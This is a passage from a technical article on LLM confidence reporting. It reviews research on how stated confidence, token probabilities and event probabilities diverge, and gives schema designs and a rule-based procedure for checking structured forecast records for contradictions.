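Suppose 70% of the possible lines of reasoning conclude "no" and 30% conclude "yes", and the model then gives each conclusion a token probability of 0.99. Every record will show 0.99, but the overall probability of "no" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. (That is still a probability of a response, so it needn't equal the chance of an on-time delivery.)

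The evidence is consistent with the formula, which is simple probability theory. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, describes the answer-token probabilities of reasoning models as heavily saturated, with the uncertainty spread over the reasoning. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in models that answered directly, but in reasoning models stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

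A model's stated confidence can be higher than its token confidence. In the worst failures reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the stated confidence is high while the first-token distribution is spread over many options.

### When stated confidence forms

A model might work out its stated confidence only when it reaches the confidence field, or it might form an assessment while answering and look it up later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions, by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer.

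The test relies on the model processing text in one direction. The researchers placed the request for a confidence rating after the answer, so at the line break directly following the answer, the model had no information that a rating would be requested. Altering the activations at that line break still changed the later rating. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25, whereas altering activations at the token just before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35. Altering activations at the token after the line break had no effect.

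The researchers also moved line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence one, even though the text of that question and its answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions of similar confidence did not produce these shifts.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues stopped certain tokens from drawing on others. When the token before the rating could not draw on the question and answer, the start of the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. When it could not draw on the line break, the start changed in about 21%. This supports the view that the model mostly retrieves an assessment formed earlier. But most ratings still began the same way, and blocking the line break had no effect with a longer prompt, so the model may also use other routes.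 Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant pathway, not the only one. They found a similar role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

The retrieved assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

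A separate process may then push the number up. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two models with three billion parameters answer a question and then rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the researchers replaced a wrong answer with the right one and changed nothing else, confidence sometimes fell sharply. Using those cases, they traced a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that make high numbers more likely just before the model writes its rating. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones.

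Both findings could be true if a model retrieves an assessment of its answer and then inflates it. Neither study tested the two steps together. If the inflation affects the confidence field but not the event probability, it would help explain a 0.95 beside a 0.03, but that is also an inference.

### Confidence, abstention and commitment

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examined whether models use confidence when they decide not to answer. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions when it had that option. Its token confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on, and it was equally likely to abstain or answer when that confidence was about 77%.

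The researchers then altered activations in Gemma 3 27B directly. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activations toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed them toward high confidence. This large difference partly follows from how they chose the direction of the push. They compared questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred the answer only slightly. Pushing along that direction strengthens the model's preference for answering over abstaining, which is close to what the experiment then measured. The result therefore shows that an internal state controls abstention, but shows less clearly that this state is an estimate of whether the answer is right.

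In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran followed this up with eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 AUROC on average. Token confidence showed no reliable difference between the two. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

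One objection is that any graded estimate will predict a decision based on it better than it predicts the truth. For the models that answered directly, Kumaran addressed this by removing the part of stated confidence that token confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier trained on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66.

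A model's mistaken belief that it is right could also explain these results. Such a belief would raise both its stated confidence and its readiness to commit, without making it more accurate. Similarly, a buyer who wrongly trusts a supplier may state high confidence in an on-time delivery and order no backup. That confidence is a sincere estimate, but it predicts the buyer's purchases better than it predicts the deliveries. Kumaran grants that a confidence signal needn't be well calibrated to count as one, and the experiments don't separate readiness to commit from mistaken belief. Either way, a high value in the confidence field is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

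### How far the fields draw on different signals

There is fairly good evidence that stated confidence and token confidence differ inside the model. *Causal Evidence* reports a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the two. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran isolated a direction in the activations associated with stated confidence but not with token confidence, and altering it changed how often the model abstained.

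The two measures may still be related. *Causal Evidence* also found that activations in Gemma 3 27B just before the answer could predict both measures, and that adding either measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. This suggests that the model derives both measures, imperfectly, from one internal state. Kumaran could not repeat the steering test in Gemma 3, where the directions for the two kinds of confidence largely coincided (a cosine similarity of about 0.80, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

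The studies also differ on where stated confidence comes from. Kumaran and colleagues found that the activations just before the answer predicted stated confidence only weakly, and that altering them had no effect on it. The task may explain the difference. In a multiple-choice test, the model has read every option before it answers, so it can assess them first, which it can't do with an open trivia question.

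Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three model families with seven to eight billion parameters. They found one direction in the activations that tracks how often a model answers a question correctly and another that tracks its stated confidence. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence.

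The small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are usually about as close to perpendicular as these two. Perpendicular directions can also give correlated readings, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. When Miao and Ungar derived the two directions by another method, the cosine reached +0.26.

Their other result matters more for structured records. The similarity of +0.26 came from a prompt that asked only for a confidence. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same text, as it does when it fills in a record, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. If this holds for larger models, putting the answer and the confidence in one record may make the confidence less informative.

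Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened 20 internal features that lead Qwen3-4B to express uncertainty with words such as "might". This corrected 32 of 34 errors when the model answered in words and 30 of 82 when it could say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 when it had to give a score. The score may depend on something other than these features, or the model's tendency to answer "5" may have been too strong for the intervention to overcome.

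All these studies compare stated confidence with token probabilities, accuracy or another way of expressing doubt, but none compares it with a written event probability in the same record. The swap experiment by Kumaran and colleagues could be adapted to do this by replacing the activations after the answer "yes" and checking whether both fields change. If only the confidence changed, that would be good evidence that the two numbers have separate sources. If both changed but still disagreed, the disagreement would more likely come from how the model turns a shared assessment into two numbers.

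## Designing the fields so that they can agree

If a model writes only one number, it no longer matters whether its confidence and event probability have separate sources. The supplier record has three numbers and an answer, but a yes/no forecast needs only the event probability *p*, from which software can compute the rest.

### One probability for one named event

A schema like this could have produced the contradictory record:

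```json
{
  "answer": "yes or no",
  "confidence": "number from 0 to 1",
  "probability": "number from 0 to 1",
  "frequency": "text"
}
```

It names no event, and it asks for nearly the same judgment four times. The repaired schema asks once:

```json
{
  "1_evidence": "text: facts that bear on the delivery date, with any arithmetic",
  "2_probability_late": "number from 0 to 1, or null if the input gives no basis for one: the probability that order 4471 arrives after 12 June"
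}
```

The software then works out the answer and the correctness probability *c*:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{"yes"} & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ \text{"no"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c = \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

The finished record looks like this:

```json
{
  "event": "Order 4471 arrives after 12 June",
  "probability_late": 0.03,
  "answer": "no",
  "probability_answer_correct": 0.97,
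  "past_orders": {
    "class": "all orders from this supplier",
    "late": 20,
    "total": 100
  }
}
```

The record can no longer show "Yes" beside 0.03. The count of past orders comes from the buyer's delivery database instead of the model. The record also states which orders were counted, so a reader can see that 20 in 100 describes all the supplier's orders and not this one. If the buyer also wants a recommendation, the software can compute it from *p* and the costs.

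The prompt in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) follows the same approach. The researchers give the model the evidence and ask for the probability of one named event as a single number between 0 and 1, leaving out the possible actions and their payoffs. They send the prompt in a separate context, five times per case, and average the five values. Leaving out the payoffs makes sense for the buyer too, since a model might give a higher probability as a precaution if the prompt mentions a $10,000 loss.

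The fields include a null option because of experiments like Usman's, in which GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers once the fields accepted "insufficient_evidence". The option won't help with every model, since the open-weight models in the same study still invented answers.

The new schema also removes a warning sign. Under the old one, a "yes" beside 0.03 showed that something had gone wrong. Now, if the model misreads the tracking data, it writes a wrong probability and the computed fields agree with it. A developer who wants a warning can ask about on-time delivery in a separate call and compare the two values.

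For a due date copied out of a contract, the schema should ask for the probability that the date is correct. For a question with three possible outcomes, such as "on time", "late" and "cancelled", it should ask for the probability of each. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared three ways of getting these probabilities in tests from November 2026. Jhang preregistered the tests, fixing the analysis before collecting the data. One prompt asked for all three probabilities and required them to total 100%. Another asked for all three without that requirement. The third method used a separate call for each outcome. In every case, software then divided each probability by the sum of the three. For example, raw values of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.07 sum to 1.02 and become 0.88, 0.05 and 0.07.

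After this rescaling, the average error was 8.7 percentage points with the required total, 7.4 without it and 7.0 with separate calls. Dropping the requirement gave a small but statistically reliable improvement, but the further gain from separate calls was not statistically reliable. Even with the requirement, the raw values summed to 102.6% on average. The simplest good choice is therefore to ask for all the outcomes together, without requiring a total, and rescale the values in software.

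Second-order confidence should have its own field with a range, such as `probability_late_90_percent_range`. The range would be about 0.01 to 0.06 for the buyer with long records and 0.00 to 0.14 for the buyer with only a few orders. A model's range needs testing against outcomes like any other forecast, so it's better to omit the field if no decision depends on it.

### Field names and instructions

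The repaired schema calls its number `2_probability_late` because "probability" alone doesn't show whether a high value is good or bad. If a record does need a confidence field, the instruction for that field can be a question. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had models grade students' explanations of mathematics problems and asked the models, "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" Burleigh chose this wording because earlier work had found that it gave smaller models their best calibration.

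Burleigh's instruction also labels 0 as "no confidence" and 100 as "certain", and the first label is unclear. A model that is guessing whether a student met a criterion has about a 50% chance of being correct, but "no confidence" suggests that it should write 0.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, use clearer labels for event probabilities, in which 0 means the event will definitely not happen, 50 means it is equally likely either way, and 100 means it definitely will happen. They spelled out the scale because some models in preliminary tests treated higher numbers as meaning less likely. The labels didn't remove the problem entirely. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave "impossible" a probability of 90% when it also had to explain its number.

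### Putting confidence after the answer

If the confidence field comes before the answer, the model has to rate an answer it hasn't written yet. Because earlier fields shape later ones, a high rating might then influence which answer it gives. Kumaran and colleagues found that models form much of their assessment just after the answer, which also favours putting confidence last.

Burleigh enforced this order by naming the field `3_Confidence`, so that the model wrote its judgment and justification first. Numbered names also keep their order if software sorts the fields alphabetically. Three small models each made 2,100 judgments about whether a student had met a grading criterion, and Burleigh compared these judgments with the majority view of three human experts.

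| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Different confidence values used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 3 |

Claude Haiku's confidence averaged 0.91 when the three experts agreed and 0.83 when they split, so it was useful for sorting cases. Gemini Flash Lite's averaged 0.99 and 0.98, a difference too small to be of much use.

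Burleigh then simulated sending each small model's less confident judgments to a larger model from the same company. The best pair was Claude Haiku with Claude Opus 4.6. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.802, compared with 0.819 for Opus alone and 0.783 for Haiku alone. The pair closed about half the gap between Haiku and Opus, cost 76% less than Opus and took 61% less time. With Gemini Flash Lite, no confidence threshold brought the pair up to the larger model's accuracy. Burleigh tried every threshold on the same judgments and picked the best, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

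The study is good evidence that a confidence field can be useful in last place, but not that last place is better than first, because Burleigh never put the confidence first. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since the same position gave an AUROC of 0.857 in one model and 0.678 in another. The main reason to put the confidence last is that a rating should follow the thing it rates.

An event probability doesn't rate an answer, so it needn't follow one. It should follow the working, which is why the repaired schema starts with an evidence field. Suppose that 10% of orders are late, and that a tracking alert goes off for 90% of late orders and 10% of the others. After an alert, the probability that the order will be late is

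$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

Jhang gave four models problems of this kind. The models were off by 5.05 percentage points on average when they wrote a probability immediately, and by 0.76 when prompted to do a short calculation first.

A rigid template for the working is riskier. In a smaller, exploratory experiment, Jhang had models fill in a starting value, a shift and a final estimate. The average error of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 fell from 24.1 points to 16.7, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini's rose from 15.7 to 25.4. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b averaged within half a point of the correct value under every format, so models that reason before they fill in the record may not need an evidence field for the arithmetic, though the field would still give a person something to check.

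### Choosing the scale

Prompts usually ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether another scale would work better. They used 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Six models answered each question and then gave their confidence as an integer. (The word "integer" earns its place in the prompt: without it, about 8% of pilot responses contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90".)

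On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42.1% of the questions and answered 85% of those correctly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

To compare scales, Dai and Wang borrow a measure called metacognitive efficiency from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. It starts from a threshold, above which a confidence counts as high. Let *H* be the share of right answers with high confidence and *F* the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Then

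$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-*d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. If the two shares are equal, it is 0, and confidence gives no information about correctness.

Meta-*d′* also depends on how hard the task is, so Dai and Wang divide it by *d′*, a corresponding measure for the task itself:

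$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

In theory, a ratio of 1 means that the confidence reflects all the information the model had about its answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. The table gives averages for the six models and a seventh, Llama-3-8B, which Dai and Wang added for this comparison.

| Confidence scale | Average meta-*d′* | Average *M*ratio |
|---|---|---|
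| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale had the highest ratio for every model, though the gain was sometimes small. GPT-5.2's ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and that of Meta's LLaMA-4 Maverick rose from 0.82 to 0.89. On the knowledge questions, the 0–20 scale kept its advantage for both models when Dai and Wang sampled tokens more randomly. It also kept its advantage for GPT-5.2 when 0 meant "certain" instead of "no confidence", although that reversal lowered the model's ratio by 0.03 on both scales.

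Unusual ranges gave worse results. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69, because the models kept writing numbers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of each model's responses were clearly outside the range.

The advantage of the 0–20 scale is uncertain. *d′* is normally calculated from performance on the task, but Dai and Wang's definition calculates it from confidence as well, using a different threshold. The ratio therefore partly compares confidence with itself, and a ratio of 0.95 doesn't mean that the model used 95% of the available information. The thresholds for meta-*d′* were 0.90 and 0.95, which are also two of the values the models gave most often. A new scale could move those common values across a threshold and change the result, even if it ranked the answers no better. AUROC would avoid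 this problem, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale. They acknowledge that an analysis without a single threshold would be more complete, and that their results may not extend to open-ended tasks.

The study also concerns confidence in an answer, and a 0–20 scale is too coarse for many event probabilities. Its steps are 0.05 wide, so a probability of 0.03 is rounded to 0.05. If a late delivery would cost the buyer $25,000 and a backup order costs $1,000, the expected loss from late delivery is $750 at 0.03 and $1,250 at 0.05, so the buyer would order the backup only because of the rounding.

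Jhang's preregistered tests also support keeping the usual scale for event probabilities. On problems like the tracking alert, four models made larger errors on scales of 0–13 and 0–15 than on 0–100. The error rose by about 6.8 points on both scales for problems stated in percentages, and by 8.2 and 11.5 points for those stated in counts. The models may have made mistakes converting to an unfamiliar scale or lost precision on it; the tests don't distinguish between these causes. Jhang didn't test 0–20, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A 0–20 scale is worth trying for confidence in an answer, with 0–1 or 0–100 for the probability of an event.

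### Frequencies and multiple estimates

People often find problems like the tracking alert easier when they get counts, known as natural frequencies, instead of percentages. Counts require fewer calculation steps. In that example, 1,000 of 10,000 orders are late. The alert goes off for 900 of these and for 900 of the other 9,000, so half of the orders with an alert are late.

There is little evidence that language models get the same benefit. Jhang gave such problems to six model configurations, with the facts either as percentages or as counts out of 10,000. In trial runs, the answers with percentages were already so close to the correct values that Jhang no longer treated the planned comparison as a formal test. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, Araya (2025) told Gemini and ChatGPT to use natural frequencies on a puzzle about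 a hidden card. Gemini reworded one percentage as "100 scenarios", kept the others and reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument. ChatGPT solved the puzzle with percentages and then again with 1,000 imagined cases.

Both experiments changed how the model received or worked through a problem, so they did not test whether a model gives a better value when it has to answer "3 in 100" instead of 0.03. Until someone tests this, there is little reason to ask for both formats. If readers prefer "3 in 100", software can convert the probability.

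A schema can also require several estimates of the same probability. In Jhang's example, the model must estimate the probability that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol answered 2% when prompted for one estimate. When prompted for five with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925%. The five values come from one response, so they aren't independent estimates, and here they add little except an impression of the spread.

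On problems like the tracking alert, asking for extra estimates increased the error. In the preregistered tests, the average error was 5.05 points with a single estimate, 7.75 with several unweighted ones and 10.51 with several weighted ones. When Jhang ignored the weights in those same weighted responses, the error changed by only 0.05 points, so almost all the harm from weights came from asking for them rather than from applying them.

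The other problems in these tests gave a different result. They asked for the overall success rate of two groups, with the facts given as either success rates or failure rates. The error was 7.89 points when models gave one estimate, 0.08 when they gave several, and 2.13 when they gave several with weights. Most of the gain from weighted estimates came from a single model, Gemma 4 26B. A short calculation reduced the error to 0.00, so it worked at least as well as extra estimates here, and it worked much better on the alert problems. Models can calculate an exact answer to both kinds of problem, but they seldom can for a forecast from emails and tracking data.

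Asking for several estimates has a more consistent effect on extreme values. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked 15 model configurations for probabilities before and after a new piece of evidence. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of responses at exactly 0% or 100% in every configuration, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. This is useful if a model writes 0% for events that do sometimes happen. However, asking for five estimates also usually reduced how far the probability moved in response to the evidence, by as much as 13.7 points. The test items specify only whether the evidence should raise or lower the probability, so they can't be used to judge which amount of movement was better.

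Extreme values are sometimes right. In the first set of preregistered tests, models were told that an outcome had happened and then gave its probability, which should be 100%. The answer from gpt-oss-120b was 10.7 points further from 100% when it gave five estimates than when it gave one. Because no estimate can exceed 100%, any spread among the estimates lowers their average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came 4.2 points closer with five estimates, so the effect depends on the model.

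In earlier studies of "multiple guesses", researchers asked models for several possible answers, each with its own probability, rather than several estimates of the same probability. Tian and colleagues found that asking for four guesses improved GPT-4's calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third. That format suits a due date that could be either of two dates in a contract, but it doesn't justify asking five times how likely a late delivery is.

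### Words such as "unlikely"

Many people prefer to read "very unlikely" rather than 0.03, and a schema can easily restrict a field to a list of such expressions. But models and people don't attach quite the same numbers to them. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions represents, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies of people.

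The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and their values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were close to people's. For "possible", the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher values than people did. Their values for "likely" and "probable" were also higher than people's, by a slightly smaller amount, though the evidence for that difference is weak. A person who reads "a late delivery is unlikely" will therefore tend to assume a lower probability than the model's value for the word.

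The probabilities given to opposite words should ideally sum to 100%. The average values for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to 85% for people and 96% for the models, so the models used these words more coherently.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a number stays the same when a model converts it into words and back. They gave each model a number, asked for a suitable word or phrase, and then asked in a new query what number the phrase represents.

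| Model | Average error after translating a number to a word and back |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 points |

The last two models did worse than a model that always answered 50, which would have an average error of 25 points. Even GPT-5.5's average error is larger than the probability in the supplier record. These averages cover the full range from 0 to 100, and errors near 0 may be smaller, but a word isn't a safe way to pass 0.03 from one program to another. The study tested each word on its own, with one prompt wording, so the values may shift when the words appear in a sentence.

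Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how models use such words about their own answers. They compiled a table of the values people assign to 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings per expression, and used it to convert a model's wording into a confidence value. On science questions, this separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones better than two standard methods that use token probabilities or repeated sampling. On grade-school mathematics, it did worse than chance. A table based on people's usage is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model's answer is right. Duan and colleagues also fit a separate table to each model's record of right and wrong answers.

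For the supplier record, the software can choose the phrase that goes with the probability, so that the two always agree. The US intelligence directive defines "almost no chance" as 1% to 5%, so a program can print that phrase and its range next to 0.03.

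## Checking a single record for contradictions

The repaired schema leaves a program little to compare, but many records come from schemas that someone else wrote and contain an answer, a confidence, a probability and a frequency. A program can check such a record for contradictions without calling the model again or knowing whether the delivery was late. The order of the checks matters because a mistake about units makes every later comparison wrong.

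### The procedure

The checks measure most gaps in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 0.03 to 0.20 is a step of 2.1 in log-odds, while going from 0.45 to 0.62, the same distance in probability, is a step of only 0.7.

```
# 1. Units: take them from the schema
for each numeric field:
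    value = number / 100 if unit is "percent" else number

# 2. Range and rounding
    if value < 0 or value > 1: fail("range")
    rounding_range = every value that would round to this one

# 3. Options that exclude each other and cover every case
if |sum of options - 1| > number of options * step / 2: fail("sum")

# 4. Answer, confidence and event probability p
if (answer is "yes" and p < 0.5) or (answer is "no" and p > 0.5):
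    fail("answer")
expected = p if answer is "yes" else 1 - p
if confidence means "the answer is right":
    if gap(confidence, expected) > tolerance: fail("confidence")

# 5. Frequency against probability
if the frequency describes cases just like this one:
    if gap(frequency, p) > tolerance: fail("frequency")
else: note("class of cases unclear")

# 6. Words against numbers
if the phrase's range does not overlap p's range: fail("wording")
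```

Here `gap(a, b)` is 0 if the rounding ranges of *a* and *b* overlap. Otherwise it is the difference between their log-odds.

The table gives the results for the supplier record, assuming the schema specifies that values are fractions and defines confidence as the probability that the answer is right.

| Check | Answer "no" | Answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Units, range | Pass | Pass |
| Sum | Skipped: no list of options | Skipped: no list of options |
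| Answer against probability | Pass | Fail: "yes" beside 0.03 |
| Confidence against expected value | Pass: 0.95 against 0.97, a gap of 0.02 | Fail: 0.95 against 0.03, a gap of 6.4 log-odds |
| Frequency against probability | Undecided: 0.20 against 0.03, a gap of 2.1 log-odds | Undecided: 0.20 against 0.03, a gap of 2.1 log-odds |
| Words | Skipped: no phrase | Skipped: no phrase |

A gap of 6.4 in log-odds means the odds differ by a factor of about 600. The "yes" version fails two checks, but changing one word in the answer would fix both, so it may have only one error.

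### Units

Suppose the program treats confidence values as percentages and reads 0.95 as 0.95%, or 0.0095. The answer "no" in the good record then appears to have almost no chance of being right, and the record fails by 8.1 log-odds. For the answer "yes" in the bad record, 0.0095 is only 0.02 away from the expected 0.03, so a program that allowed differences of up to 0.05 would accept it.

If a program drops percent signs and guesses the unit from the size of the number, treating anything up to 1 as a fraction and anything larger as a percentage, it will read percentages of 1% or less as fractions. In Jhang's birdwatcher example, one response gave five estimates as percentages and their weights as fractions. Such a program would read 0.5% as 0.5 and 1% as 1, and its weighted average would be 39% instead of 1.925%. Jhang's prompt required the percent sign, which prevents this error as long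 as the program keeps the sign.

Software can also extract the wrong number from a response. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for a single probability in plain text, but some responses also included an explanation with other numbers between 0 and 1. Rereading all the responses under one set of rules changed 125 of the 1,890 values recorded for Claude Haiku 5.5. Putting the probability in a named JSON field avoids most of this problem.

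### Ranges and rounding

Models rarely give values outside a familiar scale. Dai and Wang found no responses clearly outside a 0–100 scale, compared with 1.8% to 5.8% on a 0–73 scale. A 95 in a field meant for fractions is therefore more likely to be a percentage than an out-of-range estimate.

A probability of 0.00, given to two decimals, may mean anything under 0.005, such as 1 in 250, so the program shouldn't treat the event as impossible. The program also can't compute log-odds for 0, but it can use 0.005 instead. Potash handles the same problem by limiting all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 9.6% of answers were at or beyond those limits.

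Rounding moves a value by at most half a unit in its last decimal place. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this limit in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, where they asked models for the probabilities of stock movements to four decimal places. Rounding could add at most 0.00005 to their measure of incoherence. The average for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was about 0.0021, about 40 times as much, so rounding could not explain it.

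But a model may round more coarsely than its decimals suggest. In Dai and Wang's study, 88.7% to 96.5% of each model's confidences on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five, compared with about 21% if a model used all 101 values equally often. If a model rounds to the nearest 0.05, its 0.95 could stand for anything between 0.925 and 0.975. That range includes 0.97, so the "no" record passes. The 0.03 isn't a multiple of 0.05, so 0.01 is a better guess for the probability field's rounding step. A developer can estimate both fields' steps from a batch of past records.

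### Sums, frequencies and words

If a record lists *K* exclusive options, each rounded to a step of *h*, the sum can miss 1 by at most *Kh*/2. When the rounding errors are independent, the typical miss is much smaller, about

$$h\sqrt{K/12}$$

When three probabilities are rounded to two decimals, rounding can move their sum away from 1 by at most 0.015, and typically by 0.005. For 50 probabilities, the maximum is 0.25 and the typical error is 0.02, so three times the typical error is a more useful limit than the maximum for long lists. One list of 50 probabilities in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* sums to 0.99, which rounding easily explains.

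A correct sum is only weak evidence that the values are sound. When Potash asked for the probabilities of exclusive options, the sum's median distance from 1 was 0.02 or less for every model, including models whose answers were contradictory in other ways.

The frequency check works better with counts than with a ratio. If one order out of five was late, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.005 to 0.72, which includes 0.03. If 20 out of 100 were late, the ratio is the same, but the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.29, which excludes 0.03. The supplier record gives neither the counts nor the class of orders, so the gap of 2.1 log-odds is a reason to investigate but not yet a failure.

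To check a confidence phrase against a number, the program needs the table of ranges that the model saw when it chose the phrase. In the ten-phrase list from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, "No chance" covers 0.0 to 0.1, so it agrees with 0.03, although many readers would take it to mean 0. If the model saw no such list, the program should at least skip "possible", because Petridis and colleagues cite studies in which some people take that word to mean nearly 0% and others nearly 50%. When they gave each model the same number five times and asked for a matching phrase, the small model Gemma4 8B used about three different phrases on average.

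For small models, this check may fail too often to be useful. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models, with up to seven billion parameters, for confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13, where 1 would mean identical order. In another version of the task, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and passing scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

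Comparing words with numbers catches large errors. The model gpt-oss-20b once answered 1% when asked what probability "almost certain" expresses. Its explanation shows that it had instead estimated how often anyone would type the prompt.

### Setting the tolerance

A gap too large to come from rounding may still be noise, because a model can give different numbers when asked the same question again. The tolerance should reflect how much the gap varies between runs. Suppose three runs of the supplier question all answer "no", with confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 beside probabilities of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.05. Subtracting the expected log-odds from the stated log-odds gives −0.53, 0 and −0.75, which have a standard deviation of 0.38. A tolerance of two standard deviations would be 0.77. The "no" record would then pass even without an allowance for rounding, and the "yes" record would still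 fail by a wide margin.

Three runs of one question are too few to rely on. Potash pools the variation over *n* questions, where *r*<sub>*ik*</sub> is the gap for question *i* in run *k*:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{var}_k(r_{ik})$$

If the noise is roughly normal, a tolerance of two standard deviations flags about 500 of every 10,000 records that differ only by noise. A tolerance of three standard deviations would flag about 27.

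Potash measured a different gap, between the probability each model gave directly and the one Potash calculated from the model's answers to narrower questions. The noise is the variation in this gap across three wordings of the same questions.

| Model | Noise (log-odds) | Tolerance of two standard deviations | Highest value that passes beside 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
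| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.10 |

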